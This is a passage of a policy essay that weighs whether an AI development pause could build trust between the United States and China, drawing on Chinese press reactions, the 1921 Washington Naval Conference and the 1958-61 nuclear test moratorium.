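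The best-known case in Osgood's favour began in June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back too. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, welcomed the speech, and eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a real-world trial of Osgood's approach. But other events could also explain the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments in October 1962, and Khrushchev had agreed to test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke.

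Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar in August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Small steps are easy to dismiss in this way because the side taking them gives up little. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo advises American leaders to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. This resembles Osgood's plan, and China could dismiss it as American officials dismissed Gorbachev's offer.

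### How China reads American calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives some idea of how China might receive an American offer, but it is only a partial test because Amodei speaks for a company, Trump rejected its call the next day, and nobody had yet slowed down.

The essay also set conditions. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), stressed that Amodei wanted any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. It also noted the essay's calls for tighter restrictions on chips and distillation and for better protection of model weights.

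Much of the Chinese press concluded that the essay's purpose was to contain China. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The municipal newspaper *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) called it a Cold War script in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). A few days later, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought the American advocates and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to hold China back. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

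Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, was more careful in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), whose title calls the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Hu accepts that Amodei wants to reduce the danger, but thinks he also wants to suppress a competitor. He warns readers to consider how Washington might use a slowdown, whatever Amodei intended.

This coverage contains propaganda, but the suspicion also follows from Kydd's theory. A leader seeking dominance would give up very little by slowing down if the slowdown preserved the American lead and other measures held China back. It might even welcome such an arrangement. The conditions that make restraint safe for the United States therefore also make it a weak signal of good intentions. Amodei has a good reason for those conditions, but China cannot tell that reason from a wish to dominate.

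The foreign ministry was more guarded than the newspapers. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In that English report, Guo seems to be dismissing warnings about AI. Another report from 观察者网 (Guancha), *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), includes the question he was answering, in which a Reuters journalist asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The Chinese phrase that Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" literally means spreading threat narratives, so Guo may well have been responding to the claim about China.

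Asked again the next day, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He said that faster progress made it more important to regulate AI precisely and to improve safeguards against losing control of it. He added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution on their own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

On 8 December the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to a question about Amodei's latest position, that the world should adopt a verifiable pause that included China but that the chances of this were very low. She called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Her sentences on regulation and loss of control closely match what Guo had said on 15 September, so they look like a standing position rather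 than a response to the offer, even though her call for a framework sounds more welcoming than "fear-mongering".

Contrary to Ma's prediction, Anthropic slowed down a little at the end of November, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported the delay in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (2026) without mentioning containment. One neutral news item is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a small act that demands nothing of China provokes less suspicion than a proposal with many demands.

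A pause would probably not remove all of the distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. A pause that froze the American lead would not address that fear. In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. Most of the Chinese complaints are about these restrictions and the American aim of staying ahead, more than about American laboratories continuing their work. If the American government paused but kept its chip controls, it would address only some of these complaints.

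### The case that interests matter more than trust

People who favour continuing reply that a follower signs an agreement because it expects to lose the race, whatever it thinks of the leader's character. They argue that each advance therefore makes an agreement more attractive to the follower, and that inspections can replace trust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes, and rejects, a strategy of isolating adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", a phrase from an essay Amodei published in 2024.

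Some evidence supports this. The United States kept developing multiple-warhead missiles during the SALT arms talks and still got an agreement. China agreed to the AI dialogue in 2026 while American companies were advancing and the chip controls were in force, although it gave up nothing by agreeing. Scholars called offensive realists go further, arguing that governments must always assume the worst about each other. If so, whether a country slows down or keeps advancing has no effect on how much its rival trusts it. Yoder and Haynes's results count against this extreme version, because their players did respond to costly signals, though less than Kydd's model predicts.

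Inspections also don't solve the commitment problem, because they can show whether a leader is keeping an agreement but not whether it will demand new terms after another year of growth. A follower that expects to lose has options other than signing. The *Cairo Review* essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

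The pressure works only if Chinese leaders think they are losing something important, and much public commentary in China suggests they don't. Hu estimates that Chinese models are at most three to six months behind and considers them better integrated into the economy, and Qi's experts attribute the American debate to anxiety about a shrinking lead. State media have reasons to sound confident, so the leadership may not believe this.

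In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, doubts that China is pursuing the same goal as the United States. He says that its government mainly wants good-enough AI throughout industry and that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American focus on human-level AI. If he is right, a wider American lead in the most advanced systems would put less pressure on Beijing than the strategy assumes. Graylin also dismisses the claim that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down, and points out that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release. But he says that such rules have not slowed Chinese companies much, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits that would slow them.

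## The Washington Naval Conference: a leader that offered to scrap its ships

On 12 November 1921, at a conference it had called with the other naval powers, the United States offered to scrap all the battleships it was building. Twelve weeks later it signed a treaty with Britain, Japan, France and Italy that limited all five battle fleets until the end of 1936. In the 1920s the conference's admirers held it up as an example of what a bold gesture could do for disarmament. In Kydd's theory, the gesture would count as an unusually costly signal if American shipyards stopped work on the battleships after the offer in November, before the United States signed the treaty in February.

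### The building race

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which had a battleship's guns but gave up armour for speed. Naval officers called both types capital ships and judged a navy mainly by them. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked for a second programme of the same size, but Congress never approved it. The 1916 programme alone would have made the American navy larger than Britain's, according to the press report *Naval Armaments*. By November 1921 the United States had finished one of the 16 ships. Britain still had more ships at sea, so the United States led only in what it was building and in its industrial capacity to build more.

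Congress was less reluctant to pay for the programme than many accounts suggest. Senator William Borah put the cost of finishing the ships at $640 million and called it prohibitive. But in February 1921 the House of Representatives voted for the money and defeated an amendment that would have withheld it until Warren Harding, the president-elect, called a disarmament conference. *World's Navies* reported that month that Harding wanted to go on building without large cuts. In April the House again voted down every disarmament proposal and passed a $396 million naval bill by 217 votes to 15, according to the Taranaki Daily News (1921), a New Zealand paper that printed cables from Washington. Congress was still funding the programme that summer, but both houses backed Borah's call for talks with Britain and Japan, which showed that they also wanted a way to stop paying for it.

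Britain and Japan were under more financial strain. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, feared that if the conference failed, Britain would have to join an arms race it could no longer afford, according to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*. Japan was planning a fleet of 16 modern capital ships, and its navy took nearly a third of the national budget. Japanese delegates said they wanted to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry", quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

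### What Hughes offered

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the delegates by naming the ships that each country should give up. The Senate printed the speech and the detailed proposal as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). The main figures were:

| Country | New ships to give up | Their tonnage if completed | Older ships to scrap | Their tonnage | Total tonnage |
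|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships it had planned but not begun. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, and some were over 80% complete. Britain had not started building any of its four.

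After the scrapping, the United States would have 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. None of them would start another for at least ten years. When they began replacing old ships, the United States and Britain could each build up to 500,000 tons and Japan up to 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Hughes said the United States would scrap its ships only "if this plan is accepted", and that nobody should expect one naval power to make such sacrifices alone. He argued that if any country went on building, the others would build to match it.

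Hughes based the ratio on the existing fleets, counting unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he said that this method put Japan nearer to 5 than to 6 tons for every 10 American tons, and that he had rounded up to be generous. Because a freeze at existing strength favors whoever built most before the talks, the half-built American ships helped to justify a low figure for Japan, even though the United States was offering to scrap them.

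### Twelve weeks of bargaining

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the plan in principle within days, but asked for 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Japanese planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50% stronger than the defender to have a good chance of winning. If Japan had 60% of American strength, the American fleet would be 67% stronger than Japan's, which was enough by their estimate. If Japan had 70%, the American fleet would be only 43% stronger, which was too little.

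Hughes refused to move. Kato did not know that a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. The bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army's history, and Hughes regularly received the results. Historians at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, say the bureau learned that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were demanding. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60% with much less fear of losing the treaty.

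Kato still needed a concession he could present to the Japanese public. In 1936 American officials reviewed the minutes of his talks with Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, and Robert Pell of the State Department recorded what they found (Pell, *Memorandum of Conversation*). On 2 December 1921 Kato objected to scrapping the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed as unfinished. It had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had entered service two days earlier. Kato also asked how he could justify 60% to the public. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, because news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. In return, Japan would leave some of its own islands unfortified.

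This was closely connected to the ratio, because a fleet that crosses the Pacific without a defended base near its destination arrives with fewer ships fit to fight. A limit on bases therefore gave Japan some of the protection it had wanted from the extra tenth. Hughes first suggested that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and that the other could then leave the naval agreement. He later said he might consider Kato's freeze as part of a wider settlement. In December, the American ambassador reported that the Japanese foreign minister, Uchida Kosai, was prepared to yield on the ratio on the same basis (Warren, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). The final treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, but not on Hawaii.

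Japan also kept the *Mutsu*. The extra modern ship upset the balance, so in compensation the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones despite the ten-year holiday. A press cable of 14 December, headed *Disarmament*, described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as "unconditional", but the ambassador's telegram shows that Japan had tied it to the fortifications.

Some American naval officers thought Japan had won. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) quotes one critic calling the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. In the 1936 meeting, the diplomat Norman Davis said that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability that Japan had not kept. But the United States may not have given up very much, since it had never seriously fortified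 the Philippines, and the generals and admirals at the meeting thought the islands could not be defended anyway.

### When each country stopped building

American shipyards kept working until the treaty was signed on 6 February 1922. Builders stopped work on the *Washington* on 8 February, when the ship was 75.9% complete, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*. Work on the *South Dakota*, which was 38.5% complete, stopped the same day, according to the command's *South Dakota (Battleship No. 49)*.

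The navy secretary, Edwin Denby, ordered a halt to work on 14 ships at Harding's direction, according to *In anticipation of naval treaty* (2022), which summarises a newspaper report of 9 February. The order would save $5 million a month. A cable in the Taranaki Daily News (1922) dates the halt to 7 February, a day earlier than the navy does but still after the signing.

The amount of work the yards did during the talks is less certain. If they built each ship at a steady rate from the day they started it, they completed about another 7% of the *Washington* and 5% of the *South Dakota* in those twelve weeks. At $5 million a month, the United States spent about $14 million during the conference on the ships it had offered to scrap, or 4% of what it had already spent on them.

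The work continued in public view. The United States launched the battleship *West Virginia* on 19 November, a week after Hughes's speech. The launch was embarrassing because Britain had just suspended work on its four new ships. One newspaper ran the headline "Britain stops; America builds" above its cables, printed as *The Naval Holiday*. Supporters of disarmament in the Senate moved that the United States stop too, and thought the British decision had greatly strengthened their case. American officials gave no sign of agreeing, according to another set of cables, also headed *Disarmament*.

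So Britain stopped first and hoped others would follow. Carlyon Bellairs, a retired naval officer and politician, thought the proof of good faith mattered more than the money saved. But Britain gave up little by the standards of the time. It had not laid down any of the four ships, some preliminary work continued, and the halt would cause no delay if the plan failed. Navy General Board, a naval history website, describes the ships as bargaining chips from the start. On 19 December a minister told Parliament that the government would decide about new capital ships only when the conference ended (Hansard (1921)). The halt did hurt British workers, since one steelworks near Glasgow closed at once and put 3,000 men out of work, but it did not get the United States to stop.

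The United States offered to stop building if others did, so the case is much weaker evidence for a unilateral pause than the story of a bold sacrifice implies. It also shows that a leader can keep building during talks without ruining them. One likely reason is that Hughes had named the ships he would scrap. Any further work on them would be wasted if the treaty succeeded, so Japan had little reason to fear that the United States would use the extra months to demand better terms. The *West Virginia* was an exception, because the bargain over the *Mutsu* allowed the United States to keep it.

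The United States and Japan stopped construction before the treaty bound them. *Japanese Navy* reported that Japan ordered its yards to halt work on eight capital ships on 7 February, but the treaty did not come into force until August 1923. In the meantime, both countries could leave the unfinished hulls where they were, so they could still resume building. They left scrapping, which was irreversible, until the agreement was secure, and the United States waited until the Senate had ratified the treaty.

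### Why the United States could afford it

About 73% of the tonnage that Hughes offered to give up was in unfinished ships, compared with 29% for Britain. The United States was mostly giving up a future lead, and to gain that lead the administration would have had to persuade Congress to keep paying for construction for several more years.

The United States also kept the means to build another fleet. The treaty limited only the ships themselves, so American steelworks, shipyards, engineers and tax revenue remained. Charles Schwab, whose Bethlehem Steel company had built more naval ships than any other American firm, said at a dinner in New York that he would gladly see its war-making machinery sunk in the ocean if the conference brought permanent peace, but nobody asked him to do it. If Japan had broken the treaty, the United States could have outbuilt it again. It would have had time to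 do so because a battleship took about three years to build and was very hard to hide.

Capacity can still decay when nobody uses it. Sheffield's steel firms, which stood to gain from new orders, warned in November 1921 that the skills needed to make armour and guns depended on constant practice, and that ten years without orders would seriously weaken Britain. The American navy did fall behind despite the country's industrial advantage, though partly because Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. By 1932 the United States had only two aircraft carriers, and a bill to build up to the permitted strength passed the Senate but died in the House, according to a wartime U.S. Senate document.

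### Cruisers, and the end of the limits

The countries broke up the battleships as promised. At the end of the 18 months allowed, American officials listed the ships the navy had scrapped, as Time noted. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported on Japan's progress in dismantling its ships.

The competition moved to smaller ships, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Hughes had also proposed ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the conference failed to agree on them. Costlow, of the National Institute for Public Policy, explains that countries could build as many ships smaller than battleships and carriers as they liked, provided each stayed under 10,000 tons and carried guns of no more than eight inches. When Japan halted work on its battleships in February 1922, the head of naval construction said that the 27,000 men affected would be idle only temporarily, because the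 navy planned to bring forward smaller ships scheduled for 1924 and 1925.

A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers, largely because Britain and the United States could not agree. The 1930 London treaty did limit them, but by then many Japanese officers resented the ratio. In January 1934 Japan's foreign minister, Hirota Koki, told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratios was rational, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 and was free of the limits at the end of that year.

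Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation from 1927 to 1936, finds that the limits failed to stop the rivalry because they did not cover everything. That explains the rivalry in cruisers better than Japan's departure. Japan had accepted second place when its finances were weak and its government wanted good relations, but rejected it after conquering Manchuria and after opponents of limitation in its navy had gained power. Still, the race in battleships had stopped for nearly 15 years, a long time for an agreement of this kind.

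### How far the case applies to AI

Hughes could list every important ship by name, and his experts told him that tonnage was a fair measure of a navy, which nobody disputed as far as he knew. AI has no comparable measure of capability. DeepSeek V4 looked either two or eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests. A ratio based on such scores would give each country a reason to argue for its own tests. Data centres come closer to battleships, because they are large and slow to build, and they use a lot of power. Negotiators could count them, but would also have to find out what the chips inside were doing.

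The treatment of aircraft in 1921 is a less encouraging precedent. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because a country could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use. The same chips run business chatbots and train the most advanced models, so by Hughes's reasoning, AI would have been exempt too. A narrow limit on AI could also shift work elsewhere, as the limit on battleships led shipyards to turn to cruisers. If two countries capped only training compute, for example, their companies might put more effort into better algorithms.

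The speed of the talks matters even more. The conference took twelve weeks, while a battleship took years to build, so it hardly mattered whether a country stopped in November or February. If China needs seven to nine months to catch up with the United States after it stops, twelve weeks is 30 to 40 percent of that time. Washington and Beijing took more than twelve weeks between agreeing to hold their first AI dialogue and holding it. Hughes also began with a complete plan and a date for every step, and nobody has presented anything similar for AI.

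After a halt, the United States would be in much the same position as in 1921. It would keep its data centres, chips and researchers, and its advantage of perhaps nine to one in compute. It could safely offer to stop training more capable models for the same reason that Hughes could safely offer to scrap ships. But Chinese officials could see this as clearly as Kato could see American steelworks. Kato accepted the lower ratio after the United States agreed to limit its Pacific bases, which also worried Japan. China's complaints about chip controls suggest that it might ask for those to be loosened. That would be a bigger concession than the bases were, because extra chips would speed up China's own research.

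The comparison is weakest when it comes to knowledge. A scrapped battleship took years to replace, even though the engineers kept the drawings. A company that deleted its best AI model would still have the data, methods, people and data centres that produced it, and could probably train an equally good one in months. Its rivals would also keep whatever they had learned from the model. A promise to delete models would therefore be a much smaller sacrifice than Hughes's, and other countries would have good reason to discount it. To give up something that takes years to rebuild, an AI leader would have to dismantle data centres or chip factories, the kind of capacity that the United States was careful to keep in 1922.

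## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961: a pause held while talks went on

The Washington conference took twelve weeks, so the United States never had to pause an unfinished programme for long. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested none for 34 months, from November 1958 until September 1961, while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. They did this without a signed agreement or inspectors.

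### How the testing stopped

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower was furious about the timing and went ahead with the American series, as McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary*. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that American testing made the United States look militaristic and spared the Soviet Union pressure to accept American proposals.

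Officials disagreed about whether a halt would help the leading power. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union would narrow the gap if both kept testing. He still opposed a halt on its own, because the United States would have to abandon some weapons programmes. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents.

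That summer, experts from both sides agreed on a design for a monitoring network with 170 control posts. They thought it could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He said in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that a suspension was not disarmament in itself and would matter only if it led to more substantial agreements. Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but did not agree to a moratorium.

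The start date gave both sides a reason to hurry. Eisenhower had already told the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, to add tests to its spring series in case a halt followed, and the commission ran another series in the autumn. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower complained publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but he let the pause stand. Privately he thought there had been "more testing than thinking". Announcing an AI pause two months ahead would probably set off a similar rush to finish training runs.

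### Drifting without an end date

Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, admitted that the experts had judged their monitoring network largely on evidence from a single underground explosion, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*. After analysing the autumn tests, American scientists raised their estimate of the network's detection threshold from five kilotons to about 20. The United States then wanted more monitoring stations or more inspections, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

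The new estimate was partly wrong because Air Force scientists had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that inspectors might have to distinguish from explosions. Burr and Montford explain that secrecy kept the error hidden for several years. Better data might have narrowed the dispute but probably would not have ended it. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

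In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Soviet Union would not sign an acceptable treaty, and that the American aim was now to avoid the blame if the talks failed. Neither side wanted to be the one to walk out, so the pause continued. The United States extended it by two months, to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the Western powers did not.

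Eisenhower said on 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), that the United States would consider itself free to test from the new year but would announce any resumption first. Its laboratories would keep developing weapons in the meantime. The United States then continued its pause in testing. In October Dillon had warned against letting the Soviet Union have "a de facto uncontrolled cessation of nuclear tests", but both sides were now observing roughly that kind of cessation.

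The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960. Negotiators agreed on a ban that would exempt small underground tests, which a separate moratorium would cover. They left the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended that chance of an agreement.

### What happened to American readiness

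A country that pauses also has to decide how much of its programme to keep ready, a question the Geneva talks did not cover. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) covers it most fully. William Ogle directed tests for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the colleagues who finished the book after his death opposed a permanent ban. Their conclusions therefore need some caution, but the letters and orders from the time are good evidence of what was ready.

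In Nevada, where the United States tested underground, crews and contractors stayed busy with work on nuclear rocket engines, civilian uses of nuclear explosions, and Vela Uniform, a seismic research programme on detecting underground tests. By August 1961 Nevada had eight or ten sites that could hold a full-scale explosion, and the laboratories still had most of their experienced test staff. The Pacific, where the United States had tested in the atmosphere, had no such work. The government broke up the organisation that ran those tests and largely dismantled the site. It formally closed the military task force on 30 June 1961, nine weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

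Officials held back even the work in Nevada because they feared publicity. They charged tunnelling for weapons tests to Vela Uniform. In May 1961 Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the commission, warned that disclosure of the preparations might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. After newspapers reported on the tunnels in July, he advised doing nothing the press could pick up. Los Alamos had said in May that it had five devices available, but at the end of August it still had no permission to drill the vertical holes it wanted, and the commission had not bought the necessary cables.

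The United States therefore resumed different kinds of tests at very different speeds. It tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, though Betts cared more about meeting the date than about what the test would measure. Atmospheric testing in the Pacific took nearly eight months to restart. High-altitude testing took more than ten months, after a tracking failure and an exploding missile ruined the first two attempts in June 1962. The rockets might have failed even without a pause, so lost readiness may not explain all of that delay.

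Some of the decay went unnoticed at the time. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that during the pause his laboratory had certified weapons it had never tested, because it trusted its theories. When the laboratory later tested those weapons, some worked and others did not. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, but he was also admitting to his laboratory's mistakes.

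### The Soviet resumption

In July 1961, Khrushchev decided to end the pause and announced the decision at a Kremlin meeting, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history by the American Institute of Physics. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet bomb designer, was the only person there to object openly. He argued that new tests would teach them little and damage international security.

On 30 August, Washington time, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. The US Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence learned of the announcement in advance, but only soon enough for the White House to begin drafting a reply. The first explosion came 49 hours after the broadcast, by Time's count. Moscow blamed the Western military build-up during the Berlin crisis. It also complained about France, an American ally that had begun testing in 1960.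 That complaint was probably in part a pretext, but Moscow could make it because France had never joined the pause.

On 3 September President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, with no inspectors required. The Soviet Union tested again on 4 and 5 September, and Kennedy then ordered underground tests. Britain joined the American programme, but Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government was very reluctant and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests.

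The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, or a million tons of TNT, and one exceeded 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. A series of that size takes a long time to organise. Kennedy said in a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that secret preparations had gone on for many months while the talks continued. The Kremlin meeting in July came less than two months before the tests began, so design work must have started earlier.

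The Soviet Union had prepared during the talks, which the moratorium did not forbid. The United States had prepared too, more slowly and under another programme's budget. American scientists also ran nuclear experiments with extremely low yields, which McDonnell thinks broke at least the spirit of the moratorium. In early August 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were possible but that it had no evidence of them, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing.

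The Soviet Union made limited military gains from its tests. Kennedy said that more than half of them served to develop new weapons, and that the data would support two or three years of further work. By his figures, the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests of about a megaton or more before the series and 30 after it, while the United States had carried out 20 before the pause. Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* reported that Soviet designers had greatly improved the yield they got from each pound of weapon, where the United States had led. Yet Kennedy also said that the tests "did not give the Soviet Union superiority in nuclear power". That judgment deserves some weight because he was justifying new American tests and had reason to exaggerate the danger.

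He decided "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He rejected another pause with the laboratories on standby, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. He also wanted inspectors to look for preparations for tests as well as explosions, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. This would have gone much further than the inspections for explosions that the Soviet Union had already refused.

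### Whether the pause was worth it

John Foster, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1961, wrote in the foreword to Ogle's book that the moratorium showed the Soviet Union could prepare in secret while the United States restrained itself. This fairly describes what happened in the Pacific. But the United States lost only months, while the Soviet Union had gone almost three years without tests. If Quarles was right that continued testing would narrow the gap, the pause protected the American lead for most of that time. A mutual halt can benefit the leader even if the follower chooses when to end it.

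The pause deserves less credit for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The United States first offered a ban limited to atmospheric tests in April 1959, during the pause, but Khrushchev called it "deceptive to the world" and kept rejecting the idea until the late spring of 1963. By then the two countries had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 and had come close to war over Cuba. The talks had also continued after testing resumed. The years of talks in Geneva did show both governments which tests they could detect without inspectors, and the treaty banned those tests. They could have learned this without pausing their tests, although the talks might not have lasted as long.

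The pause may also have only postponed many tests. Between 1953 and 1958 the three countries averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. At that rate they would have carried out roughly 110 during the 34-month pause. The burst of testing in 1961 and 1962 made up for many of those tests.

In January 1963 Kennedy paused testing again, but only underground tests in Nevada, while negotiators met in Washington and New York. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said that the United States would stay ready to test at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. The talks failed, and testing resumed in February. The pause had delayed testing by a few weeks, and nobody had to break a promise to end it.

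### Gorbachev's pause of 1985 to 1987

In August 1985 Gorbachev began a moratorium that the United States never joined. It is a clearer case for judging whether one country's pause leads its rival to pause too. He extended it several times, and in 1986 he let scientists from an American environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, the kind of access that Khrushchev had feared.

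The memory of 1961 made it harder to win support for the offer. Foster's foreword, written a month after Gorbachev's pause began, mentions the pause and then Kennedy's remark that if the Soviet Union fooled the Americans twice, it would be the Americans' own fault. The weapons laboratories also wanted to test for reasons that were unrelated to trust and that seismic instruments in Kazakhstan did not address. Thorn told Congress that September that without explosions the laboratories could not judge how serious a defect in a stockpiled weapon was, or confirm a repair.

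The Soviet halt of March 1958 was more successful. It put pressure on Eisenhower, and within five months he offered to stop testing too. But some of his advisers believed that a mutual halt would favour the United States. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a unilateral pause works best when the rival already has reasons to want a pause.

### Readiness and notice in an AI pause

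American AI companies would probably stay readier to resume during a pause than the Pacific test organisation did. They would still run their existing models and do safety research, so their data centres and most of their engineers would keep working, as the crews in Nevada did. The weak point would be the small teams that plan and repair the largest training runs, whose members might leave for other work. A company could keep them busy designing its next model and preparing the data. Chinese officials would see that work much as Kennedy saw the Soviet preparations.

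The same work in China would worry Washington, and it would be harder to see than a test site. If a pause banned only large training runs, each side could use the pause to prepare its next run and start as soon as the pause ended. In 1961 the United States could withstand the surprise because its existing arsenal still deterred an attack. An AI leader might have less time to respond.

Negotiators could at least agree beforehand on how long a pause lasts and how much notice a country must give before it resumes. In 1959 Eisenhower promised that the United States would give notice before it resumed testing, but he did not say how much. The Soviet Union gave 49 hours' notice when it resumed. A notice period would have protected the side whose readiness had slipped furthest only if it was as long as that side needed to restart, which was nearly eight months for American atmospheric tests.

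## How a lagging state can use talks to gain time

A government that is behind can gain from talks even if they never produce an agreement, as the Soviet Union did when it prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while negotiators were still meeting in Geneva. This works only if the talks delay something the government fears, such as sanctions, a military attack or the leading state's next advance, and its own programme keeps advancing in areas the talks do not cover. The extra time is of little use if the talks freeze the work it most needs to do.

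Suppose a country needs two plants before it can make nuclear fuel. The first needs four more months of work and the second needs twelve. The country can work on both at once, so it will be ready in a year. If it suspends work on the first plant for eight months, it will still finish both by month 12. If it suspends work on the second for eight months, it will finish in month 20. Inspectors would see a genuine eight-month halt in either case, but only the halt at the second plant would delay the programme.

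Long talks are weak evidence of stalling, because sincere governments also bargain slowly. They have to consult ministries and allies, and they hold out for better terms. If the leading state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is sincere, and expects 80% of sincere governments and 90% of stalling ones to miss a deadline, then a missed deadline should lower its estimate only to 37%.

### Iran and the Europeans, 2003 to 2005

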